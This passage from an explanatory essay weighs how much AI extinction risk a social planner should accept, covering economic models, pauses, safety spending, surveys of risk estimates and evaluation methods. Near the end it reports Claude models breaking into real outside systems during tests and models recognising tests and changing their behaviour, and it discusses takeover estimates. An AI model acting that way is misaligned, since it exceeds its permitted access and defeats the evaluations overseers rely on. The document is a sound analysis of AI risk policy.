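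The critic has the stronger point, because even a little concern for future people greatly lowers the threshold p*. In the opening example, giving them 1% of full weight lowered it from 90% to 3.5%. Keeping the threshold high requires giving future people almost no weight or doubting that humanity has a long future to lose.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is harsher in a published reply. He reads the paper as mostly an argument for speeding AI up, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But the paper's most quotable line, the comparison with surgery, appears without a reminder that the analysis leaves out future generations.

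### If AI minds took our place

Extinction has a value of zero in the models because nobody is left to enjoy anything. That may be wrong if the AI that replaced humanity had experiences. A planner who counted the AI's welfare would give extinction some other value, WE, and the threshold would become (WA − W0)/(WA − WE).

In the earlier case, total welfare is 100 on the safe path and 110 if AI succeeds. If WE is zero, p* is 9.1%. If AI minds would enjoy a total welfare of 50 after human extinction, p* rises to 16.7%. If their welfare would be 100, the planner would accept any risk. If it would be above 110, the planner would prefer human extinction to survival. If the AI minds would suffer, with a total welfare of −100, p* falls to 4.8%.

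The planner must also consider whether such minds would exist if people survived. Suppose AI minds with a welfare of 50 would appear after any deployment, whether or not humanity survived. Success would then be worth 160, and p* would be 55%. But if the safe path would eventually produce the same minds, that path would be worth 150, and p* would return to 9.1%. Counting AI welfare is therefore a reason to take risks now only if refusal would prevent those minds from ever existing.

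In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that this way of thinking is dangerous in practice. He argues that some people at AI companies want to maximize total welfare, imagine a universe full of happy AIs, and might risk human extinction to create it. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises the article and urges effective altruists to have an answer ready.

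Someone who counts AI welfare would naturally answer that happiness matters whoever feels it, and that ignoring a mind because it runs on a computer would be arbitrary. This is a serious argument for treating AI minds well if they exist, but a much weaker one for risking human survival, because the AI that caused extinction might feel nothing or might suffer. If it had a 10% chance of flourishing with a welfare of 50, and otherwise had no welfare, WE would be 5 and p* would rise only from 9.1% to 9.5%.

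That reassurance fails if the AI minds' potential welfare is large enough. A 1% chance of AI minds with a total welfare of 10,000 also makes WE equal to 100, and the planner again accepts any risk. Hendrycks's worry is therefore closely related to fanaticism, since a small chance of a vast happy population can outweigh everyone now alive. The person-affecting view avoids this conclusion because it gives no weight to creating new minds, human or artificial. A planner who holds this view accepts the highest risks for longer human lives but none for the sake of AI successors.

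### A 10% chance for everyone, or certain death for 10%

The models of Jones and Bostrom also both treat a given chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of that share of people. A footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected share of people who die. Under the simplest model, killing 97% of humanity for certain would therefore be acceptable, provided the remaining 3% could each expect another 1,400 years of life. Many people who might consider a gamble with a 97% chance of extinction would find that trade monstrous.

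Jones's planner is likewise indifferent between the certain death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance that everyone dies. If later generations count, this indifference requires that the population never recover from the 10% loss. In Jones's model, if a tenth of the people die, the population is a tenth smaller at every later date.

In reality the survivors could have more children. Suppose the population returned to its old size within a few generations. If 10% of people were certain to die, the victims would then lose about 40 years each, but the long future would be almost unaffected. A 10% chance of extinction would take the same number of years on average from people now alive, and would also put every later generation at risk. With a million-year future and a constant population, the expected loss from the extinction risk is 25,000 times as large as the loss from the certain deaths.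 On the total view, this is by far the strongest reason to treat extinction as special, but a person-affecting planner would need a different one.

One candidate is the argument that people have evolved to fear shared risks more than separate ones, which Growiec and Prettner take from the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson. A family line might have members who each leave three offspring in good times and one in bad times, with equal chances of both. If each member's luck is independent, the line doubles in a typical generation and grows about 1,000-fold in ten. If the members share their luck, five good generations and five bad ones multiply the line by only 3^5, or 243. A shared disaster that left no offspring would end the line.

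*The Paradox of Doom* extends the idea from lost offspring to extinction. A purely selfish person does not care whether they die alone or with everyone else. If the yearly risk of individual death is 1% and that of human extinction is 0.1%, such a person discounts the future at about 1.1% a year. Someone who values descendants as much as themselves, in a population of constant size, discounts it at only 0.1%, because new births make up for individual deaths. A discount rate based on passing on genes falls between the two, because a child carries only half of each parent's genes.

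This leads to the paradox in the title. If people came to believe that the yearly extinction risk was 0.2%, the altruist's discount rate would double, and spending now to protect later generations would look less worthwhile. The exception is a measure that people expect to bring the extinction risk back down, because that would lower the discount rate too.

Evolution may explain why people fear extinction, but that would not establish how much a planner should fear it, because natural selection favours genes that persist whether or not their carriers' lives go well. This fear may also be weaker than Jones supposes. A commenter on Bostrom's paper cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it most directly.

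### Separating caution from patience

Epstein–Zin preferences also allow a planner to treat shared risk as worse, because they separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. They could describe the people in Trammell's examples, who save as if γ were low but invest as if it were high.

For a one-off risk, a simple version keeps the totals W0 and WA and adds a second number, a, for aversion to gambles over the whole future. The planner values a gamble at the sure amount of welfare that would be equally good:

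sure amount = (average of W^(1−a))^(1/(1−a))

When a is zero, this is ordinary expected welfare. For values of a below 1, the threshold becomes

p* = 1 − (W0/WA)^(1−a)

In Jones's model with γ at 2 and 10% growth, W0 is 325 and WA is 341.7. The threshold is 4.9% when a is 0, 2.5% when a is 0.5, and 0.5% when a is 0.9. When a is 1 or more, the planner refuses any risk, because even a tiny chance of zero welfare reduces the gamble's value to zero. That last result should not be taken too seriously, because it depends on giving extinction a value of exactly zero, a choice that was harmless under expected utility but now affects the answer.

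This kind of caution makes extinction worse than the deaths it involves only if the planner applies it to humanity's total welfare. An individual with the same preferences would dislike a 10% risk of death equally, whoever else faced it. But a planner who is cautious about total welfare would prefer the certain death of 10% of people to a 10% chance of extinction, because the first is a known loss and the second risks everything. With a at 0.5, that chance of extinction is as bad as the certain loss of 19% of total welfare. We can't infer the right value of a from markets, since people's investments and insurance reflect only how they feel about risks to themselves.

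### Is it fairer to share the danger?

Fairness supports the opposite conclusion. If 10% of people die, the survivors enjoy the benefits of AI while the victims bear all the harm. With a 10% chance of extinction, either everyone benefits or everyone dies. An egalitarian planner might therefore prefer that risk to the certain death of 10%, especially if it were known in advance that the victims would be old, poor or from one country. Choosing the victims by lottery would give everyone the same chance of dying, but the outcome would still be unequal.

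The argument becomes hard to believe when taken to its extreme. Growiec and Prettner describe a planner who cares only about the worst-off person. If people killed by the planner's choice count, one certain death is as bad as any outcome can be. The planner would then prefer a 99% chance that everyone dies to the certain death of one person, because the gamble leaves a 1% chance that nobody dies.

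For a planner who counts only the living, the two kinds of risk are equally bad apart from their effect on equality, so even a milder concern for equality could reasonably decide between them. That concern would be too weak to change the choice of a planner who gives even 1% of full weight to a million-year future. For that planner, the later generations lost in a shared catastrophe would still matter 250 times as much as the lives cut short, and those generations would get no benefit from the fairness of the gamble.

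## Are waiting and paying for safety better than refusing?

A planner who finds AI too dangerous today can still deploy it later. The risk may fall with time, people may learn how large it is, and they can pay to reduce it. The models so far leave out these possibilities because their planner either deploys AI at once or never does.

### The price of a year's delay

In Jones's one-off model with γ = 2 and 10% growth, the safe path is worth 325 and successful AI is worth 341.7. If the extinction risk today is 4%, deploying now is worth 0.96 × 341.7 = 328, so a planner who must either deploy now or never deploy would deploy now.

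Postponing a successful launch costs each person 0.67 units of welfare for every year of delay. But if AI is going to kill everyone, a year's delay gives people one more year of ordinary life, worth 6 units. The expected gain forgone by waiting a year is therefore 0.96 × 0.67 − 0.04 × 6 = 0.40. On the other side, any fall in the risk makes it more likely that people get the full 341.7. Waiting pays as long as

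yearly fall in p × WA > (1 − p) × L − p × u

where L is the yearly loss from postponing a success and u is flow utility today. Dividing 0.40 by 341.7 gives 0.12 percentage points. If another year of work would cut the risk from 4% to below 3.88%, the planner should wait.

(Bostrom's launch dates for people alive today come from the same kind of comparison.)

The next table applies the rule year after year, for risks that fall by a constant proportion each year.

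| Curvature γ | Risk today | If the choice is now or never | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 30% | Deploy | Wait 19 years | Wait 21 years | Wait 16 years |
| 2 | 4% | Deploy | Deploy now | Wait 12 years | Wait 11 years |
| 2 | 10% | Refuse | Never deploy | Wait 43 years | Wait 23 years |

The planner with logarithmic utility would accept a 30% risk if there were no alternative. But if the risk falls by 10% a year, the same planner waits 16 years and launches at 6%. Willingness to accept a high risk is therefore a poor reason to launch soon. Waiting can also make AI worth launching when a planner would otherwise reject it, since a 10% risk that falls by 10% a year reaches 1% after 23 years and is then worth taking.

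A slow fall in the risk may not be enough, because the threshold, p*, falls too. People on the safe path keep getting richer and so have less to gain from AI. With γ at 2, p* drops from 4.9% today to 2.4% in 35 years, or about 2% a year. A risk that starts above the threshold and falls by only 1% a year never drops below it.

### Pauses in Jones's other model

In *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, Houlden (2024) adds pauses to the model in which the planner chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. Jones assumed that the economy stops growing once the AI is off. Houlden assumes that it then grows by 2% a year, which makes running the AI less attractive. With almost logarithmic utility, 10% growth while the AI runs and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15.

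Houlden then considers a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It raises welfare only if curvature is low and either the planner is patient or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, the discounted value of the future rises by 3.27%. When the pause lowers welfare, the loss is around 0.4%.

Houlden originally concluded that longer pauses would be worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and the planner had either a low discount rate or only slightly curved utility. This conclusion is no longer reliable, because Houlden reported in August 2025 that the code behind the table of best pauses had settled on local optima, which are better than nearby answers but not all others. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed, but the post still shows the old table.

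A separate calculation with the same ingredients supports the same conclusion. It assumes that γ is 2, the discount rate is 2%, and the yearly risk falls by 10% for each year of the pause. The best pause is then about 14 years, which raises total welfare from 328.9 to 332.0. After the pause, the planner runs the AI for six years instead of two and a half, but the total extinction risk falls from 2.4% to 1.5%.

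Houlden doubts that a pause would make AI safer unless people also invested in safety while it lasted.

### Waiting to find out

Waiting can be valuable even if AI gets no safer. Suppose AI is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10% risk of extinction, and nobody knows which. The average risk is 5%, just above the threshold of 4.9%, so a planner who has to decide now refuses and gets 325. If research will settle the question in ten years, the planner can wait and deploy only if AI turns out to be harmless, which is worth 330.6. Economists call the difference option value, and either deploying now or banning AI permanently would eliminate it.

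*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that spreads from one sector of the economy to the next. The technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, they come to light at an unpredictable time, and some of the sectors that already use it cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes the planner a little more confident that there won't be one. The best policy in the model is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and to speed up adoption later.

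In the numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using the technology are then stuck with damages of one to five times their output. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the planner's estimate of the chance of one falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years without one it falls to 3%.

Surprisingly, adoption takes longer to complete when the new technology grows faster. If it grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, adoption is complete after about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, adoption takes almost 60. By their formula, the faster technology gets its first users after about nine years instead of 18, but after 40 years only 30% of sectors should be using it, compared with more than three quarters for the slower one.

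This happens for two reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage is proportional to the technology's power, so the harm in a sector that cannot switch back grows as fast as the technology does. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less. If damages are smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

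I would change the paradox before applying it to extinction. Their planner has a γ of zero and discounts at 4%, so total welfare is finite only if growth stays below 4%, and the 3.8% case is already close to that limit. As growth approaches the limit, the expected damage approaches infinity and the best level of adoption falls to zero. By contrast, in Jones's one-off model, where extinction is the only danger and utility is curved, delay sacrifices more welfare when growth is faster. With γ at 2 and a very small risk, the risk has to fall by 0.20 percentage points a year to justify waiting if AI brings 10% growth, and by 0.25 points if it brings 30%.

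The value of learning before an irreversible step does carry over, but it depends on the warning coming first. A decade without warning signs is reassuring only if dangerous AI would have shown some in that time without killing everyone.

### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that society discovers harms only through use, which favours early adoption.

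His model has two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but if it turns out to be harmful it also does damage of 4. A planner who could learn nothing would use it only if the chance of harm were below 25%. At 35%, full use in the first period has an expected loss of 0.4. It also shows whether AI is harmful, and if so the planner withdraws it. There is a 65% chance that it is harmless, and if the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first, that adds 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585. The planner should go ahead, and would do so up to a 39% chance of harm. (The manuscript prints a minus sign in the formula for this limit where its own derivation gives a plus.)

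If early use cannot be undone, the planner is cautious again. At a 20% chance of harm, the planner would begin at about 69% of full use rather than 100%. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people survive and can learn from.

A limited release is a compromise between the two positions. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that a regulator either allow a system's immediate release or require a trial with a small number of users, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. When they first presented the idea, many people found it implausible that a firm would hold back a product to learn about its dangers to society. Guerreiro and his coauthors now cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example.

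When the risk is extinction, the trial has to be much safer than full deployment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system would kill everyone if deployed, and a trial would detect four out of five lethal systems. A system that passes then has a 2.2% risk of killing everyone, which is low enough for Jones's planner to accept when γ is 2. The trial raises expected welfare from 325 to 333.5, and the planner would run it even if it carried an extinction risk of up to 2.5%. Some early use can therefore make sense even when the worst outcome is irreversible, as long as the trial systems are too weak to cause that outcome but similar enough to the stronger ones for the trial to be informative.

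### How much should people spend?

In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much to pay to make it less dangerous. He starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts put the catastrophic risk from AI at least that high. Jones admits the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and few people think the 4% was the best possible response.

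The value of a statistical life gives a larger number. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of GDP a year.

But this is what people would pay to make the risk disappear, and money may not do that. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives once, after ten years. Half of it is beyond anyone's power to remove. Spending one full year's GDP removes half of the rest, a second year's GDP removes half of what then remains, and so on:

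risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of GDP spent)

Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years on reducing the risk from AI, even if they care only about themselves. If they also care about one future generation as large as the present population, the figure is 29.5%. Across 10 million combinations of assumptions, the average is 8.1% for selfish people and 18.4% for people who also care about the future generation. In a third of the selfish cases, the best amount to spend is zero, because the risk is very small or too hard to reduce.

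These figures are much too high because of a mistake in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it counts the cost of ten years of spending as if it were the cost of one. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 each year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person, and in the model this only lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $33,000, and removing the whole risk would be worth $100,000.

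With the full cost included, the best amount to spend on safety is 15.8% of GDP when the risk is 10%. When the risk is 1%, the first dollar spent buys only 42 cents' worth of safety for people alive today, so the best amount is zero. Jones's conclusion that selfish people should spend heavily therefore fails at his own baseline. Counting the future generation raises the best amount at a 1% risk to 4.9%.

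It can still hold if safety is cheaper than he assumes. The table repeats the corrected calculation for people alive today, using different guesses for the cost of removing half of the removable risk.

| Cost of halving the removable risk | Best yearly spending, 1% risk | Best yearly spending, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of one year's GDP (Jones's baseline) | 0 | 15.8% of GDP |
| 10% of one year's GDP | 2.0% | 5.2% |
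| 1% of one year's GDP | 0.5% | 0.9% |

This cost is the assumption that matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Economists have studied the value of life for decades, but nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, so Jones tries a wide range of values. The best budget doesn't rise steadily with effectiveness, because people should keep their money if spending it achieves very little, and a small budget is enough if it achieves a great deal. In the bottom row, half a percent of GDP a year removes almost all of the risk that money can remove.

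### Seven-eighths of consumption, forever

Growiec and Prettner ask how much the planner would pay for a guarantee of safety. With logarithmic utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The planner would give up 25% to remove a 1% risk of extinction at takeover plus a 1% risk 50 years later.

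Giving up 87.5% of consumption would always leave people about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been, because at 30% growth consumption increases eightfold in that time. The start would be painful, since consumption would fall at once to an eighth of today's level and take about seven years to recover. Postponing AI would avoid this drop, because people would keep what they have in the meantime. By the same formulas, the planner would accept a delay of about eight years if that removed the risk. The 25% sacrifice for the smaller risks corresponds to about one year's growth.

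These prices also depend on the assumption that nobody can stop AI. A planner who can refuse AI would pay no more for safe AI than its advantage over the ordinary economy is worth. In Jones's one-off model with γ at 2 and 10% growth, that limit is 67% of consumption, however dangerous the unsafe version would be.

### Several catastrophes at once

People might also pay to avoid dangers other than AI. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015), which Jones cites, argues that society cannot judge such dangers one at a time. Even if preventing each catastrophe is worth its cost on its own, preventing all of them may not be.

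Suppose that consumption doesn't grow, γ is 2, a year of life is worth 6 times annual consumption, and humanity faces five separate dangers, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. The planner would give up 37.5% of consumption to remove any one danger and 71% to remove all five. The amounts for single dangers can't be added, since they sum to 187.5%, more than all consumption. The combined amount is smaller because giving up consumption to remove one danger leaves people poorer, and the poorer they are, the more each further loss of consumption hurts them.

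Judging each safety programme separately can also leave society worse off than doing nothing. With only two such dangers, expected flow utility is 0.81 × 6 = 4.86. If removing one costs 30% of today's consumption, utility in a surviving world falls to 5.57, but the chance of survival rises to 90%, so expected utility rises to 5.01. Removing both costs 60% and lowers expected utility to 4.5. A government that assessed each programme as if it were the only one would approve both.

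A large willingness to pay for AI safety therefore draws partly on money that could instead prevent pandemics or nuclear war. This matters little if safety costs half a percent of GDP, but a great deal if it costs 15%.

### When refusal is permanent

Permanent refusal is still the best choice if waiting and spending on safety would leave too much risk. The earlier planner, with γ at 2, faced a 10% risk that fell by 10% a year. If 1 percentage point of that risk is permanent and only the rest falls, the planner waits about 24 years and deploys at a total risk of 1.8%. If 3 percentage points are permanent, the planner never deploys, because by the time the total risk gets close to 3%, the threshold has fallen below 3%.

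With logarithmic utility, a permanent risk would have to be about one in three to have the same effect. Spending on safety can change these results even if it only speeds up the removal of risk that would have disappeared anyway. With γ at 2, removing that risk today would leave the permanent 3%, which is below today's threshold of 4.9%, so the planner would deploy at once if the price were low enough. Only a permanent risk above today's threshold rules out AI no matter how little safety costs.

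Such a persistent risk could arise if the danger and the benefit had the same source. Growiec and Prettner expect growth of 20% to 30% only if people hand their most important decisions to AI. If the extinction risk comes from that handover, keeping people in charge would remove both the risk and most of the extra growth.

The planner is unlikely to know in advance which part of the risk is permanent. But at a 10% risk, AI isn't worth deploying this year anyway, so the only cost of reconsidering next year is the research spending.

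## How do the thresholds compare with estimates of the actual risk?

Current estimates of the risk from AI range from practically zero to about one in two, a range that includes nearly every threshold economists have derived. The estimates also cover different events and different periods.

Paul Christiano gave some of the highest recent estimates in November 2026. He helped invent the technique of training AI systems on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke as a private citizen. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions. He put the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*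 (2026).

Takeover and extinction are different outcomes. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with goals would "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

Most of the other well-known estimates are older. The philosopher Toby Ord published his in 2020. A forecasting tournament in 2022 collected estimates from AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The Australian Treasury lecture relies on a survey that 2,778 AI researchers answered in 2023, although it appeared in a journal in 2025.

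| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | A century | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Human extinction from AI | To 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | Human extinction from AI | To 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Long run | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
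| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover, if companies fail to act | Three years | Near 50% |

Christiano now gives a single year the same 10% that Ord gave a whole century.

Prediction platforms are more useful for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive than for estimating the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner report that, as of April 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of transformative AI was 2032. But nobody can collect on a correct bet that everyone will die, so traders and forecasters have little to gain from predicting extinction.

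Some experts reject the high figures. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that nobody needs to worry about AI killing everyone by 2030. Benthall (2026) complains in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that the people who give such estimates rarely define the hazard, and asks which outcomes count as "similarly bad".

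### Which planners would deploy?

If each estimate were simply the chance that deployment kills everyone, the planners would decide as follows:

| Planner | p* | Risk of 0.38% | Risk of 5% | Risk of 10% | Risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 2 | 0.001% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5 | 0.28% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
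| Jones, γ = 2 or 3, AI raises only consumption | 2–8% | Deploy | Depends on γ and growth | Refuse | Refuse |
| Jones, γ = 2 or 3, AI also halves mortality | 25–30% | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy | Refuse |
| Either model, logarithmic utility | 36–45% | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy | Refuse |
| Counts only people alive now, who would live ten times as long | 90% | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |

But none of the estimates is exactly that number. For example, if half of all takeovers killed everyone and the rest left people with lives half as good as in a successful future, a 10% risk of takeover would be as bad as a 7.5% risk of extinction.

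Another correction raises the risk estimates, and it can be larger. Most estimates combine the chance that AI becomes extremely powerful with the chance that powerful AI turns out badly, but a planner deciding whether to deploy such an AI needs only the second. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of takeover on the same path at well over 10%. If only a superintelligence could take over, dividing the second figure by the first gives a risk of more than 30% once it exists.

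The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. Someone who gives AI a 2% chance of becoming transformative this decade and a 0.2% chance of killing everyone implicitly thinks that transformative AI would carry a 10% risk of extinction. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is more thoroughly sceptical. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject both the utopian and the dystopian forecasts. If they are right, the planner's dilemma may never arise, because AI will bring neither explosive growth nor a takeover.

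### The risk that deployment adds

The published figures also measure the total chance that AI ends in disaster, whoever builds it. A planner needs to know how much higher the risk is after deploying than after refusing, and some risk remains after refusing if someone else goes ahead.

Suppose that if the planner refuses, a rival deploys with probability q, and that the rival's AI has an extinction risk of pR. If launching first would keep the rival out, the planner should deploy when

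(1 − p) × WA ≥ q × (1 − pR) × WA + (1 − q) × W0

If the rival's AI is exactly as dangerous as the planner's, the threshold is the same as before, however likely the rival is to deploy. The planner's decision then matters only if the rival would hold back, which leaves the original choice between AI and the safe path. The chance that someone else will deploy AI anyway is therefore not a reason for this planner to accept a higher risk.

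A more reckless rival does change the planner's decision. In Jones's model with γ at 2 and 10% growth, the planner would normally refuse a 10% risk. But if a rival's AI would carry a 20% risk, deploying becomes the better choice once the rival is more than 34% likely to deploy. This assumes that the planner's launch prevents the rival's. Two developers who each consider the other reckless can easily both launch. If the dangers are independent, the total risk is then 28%, which is worse than the 20% risk if the rival launches alone.

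Refusing also requires being able to keep the technology from others. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security is too weak to prevent theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate that fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve. Until then, if a company built a dangerous system and held it back, an adversary might steal it and use it.

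For many decisions, the change in risk matters more than the total. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he doesn't know how worried to be. But he argues that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That holds whether the total risk is 2% or 20%.

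### Can anyone measure a risk this small?

A planner who needs the risk to be below 0.001% also needs a way to check that it is. A run of n independent trials without a failure gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the risk is below 4.9% would therefore take about 60 such trials, compared with about 1,070 for 0.28% and about 260,000 for one in 87,000. Nobody could safely run even one of these trials, because each would have to give an AI system a real opportunity to take over.

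Developers therefore study behaviour in less dangerous settings, where they have plenty of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The search found four. An earlier, much smaller search had missed one of them because it overlooked some transcripts in which the model had internet access. Even a perfect search would mainly show how current models behave, and more capable models might behave differently. Models can also recognize that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, as Christiano warned in a lecture reported by Gibbs in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026).

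Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from several claims rather than from direct trials. For example, it calls severe and pervasive undetected misalignment "very unlikely" and says safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. If those phrases meant a 1% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance that the safeguards work, the remaining risk would be 0.4%. Jones's planner would accept that risk, but Growiec and Prettner's would not.

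METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was light and relied only on that report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

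METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on far more internal data, also found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This matters for the planner because the best evidence that the models were safe was their limited capability, and transformative AI will not be limited in that way.

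Better tests would help only up to a point, because the argument for safety may contain a mistake. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the risk is really 5%. The overall risk is then 0.05%, more than 40 times the lowest threshold. Ord and two colleagues made this point in 2010 about the safety of particle colliders.

A limit of 0.001% is not unreasonable by the standards of other industries, especially since extinction would kill everyone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a guideline of no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Aviation regulators want failures that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A reactor that just met its guideline would exceed a 0.001% risk of core damage in little more than a month, and an airliner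 at its limit would reach 0.001% after 10,000 flight hours.

AI lacks the kind of evidence engineers use to estimate the risks of aircraft and reactors. They measure how often each part fails, work out which combinations of failures would be fatal, and correct their calculations after accidents, so they don't need to fly an aircraft for a billion hours to check it. Even so, the world's power reactors have had at least five meltdowns in roughly 20,000 years of combined operation, or about one per 4,000 years, mostly in older designs. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and Growiec and Prettner point out that alignment leaves no room for trial and error.

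### When p itself is uncertain

The planner can decide without proof, though, because only the average of the plausible risks matters for a one-off choice under expected utility. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, the planner treats it as about 5%. The spread matters only if the planner can wait for research to show which figure is right.

This average depends almost entirely on the weight given to the pessimists' 10% figure. Replacing the optimists' 0.01% with one in a billion would still leave it at 5%. The planner would have to give the 10% figure a weight of less than 2.7% to bring the average below 0.28%. To bring it below one in 87,000, the planner would have to be about 99.99% sure that the pessimists were wrong, even if the optimists put the risk at zero. In practice, that threshold rules out deployment, because no existing evidence could justify such confidence.

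It also means that medians, which most surveys report, are the wrong statistic. If nine of ten equally credible experts say 0.1% and the other says 50%, the median is 0.1% but the average is about 5.1%. In the survey of AI researchers, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability above 10%, depending on the question's wording.

For a continuing risk, the chance of survival depends on uncertainty about the yearly rate as well as on its average. If the risk is known to be 1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a century. If it is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year, the average is still 1%, but the chance of survival is 57%, because humanity is certain to survive if the risk is zero.

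Many people find it reckless to treat a guessed 5% risk like a measured one. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the standard alternative, in which the planner judges each option by the worst plausible probability. With a range from 0.01% to 10%, the planner would act as if the risk were 10% and refuse the technology unless the threshold was at least 10%. The lecture gives a reason for this caution, which is that nobody can learn from a final failure and try again.

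This rule can give odd results. The planner would prefer a known risk of 9% to one that is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, although the second averages about 5%. The decision also depends on which risks count as plausible, and a planner who finds it plausible that AI would certainly cause extinction must always refuse. In other cases the rule favours deploying AI. Suppose the plausible risk of extinction from other causes runs from zero to 20%, and AI would eliminate it. In Jones's model, refusing then yields 0.8 × 325 = 260 in the worst case, while deploying AI with a 10% extinction risk yields 0.9 × 341.7 = 307.5.

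A stricter rule, maximin, ranks choices only by their worst possible outcomes, however unlikely those are. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that a person who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

The lecture also warns that official estimates may be too low, because the record is thin and nobody has yet thought of some of the dangers. That is a good reason to raise the estimate of p, which a planner who maximizes expected welfare can do without adopting a new decision rule.

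### Deciding without a planner

Real developers have different incentives from the planner. An executive might expect the same future as everyone else, with γ at 2, but also win a personal prize for launching first. Without a rival, the prize would have to be worth more than three extra years of life for the executive to accept a 10% risk of extinction. If an equally dangerous rival is 90% likely to launch anyway, a prize worth about four months of life is enough. The rival reduces the effect of the executive's choice on the world but not the size of the prize. Competition therefore raises the risk that real developers accept, even though it would not raise the risk that the planner accepts.

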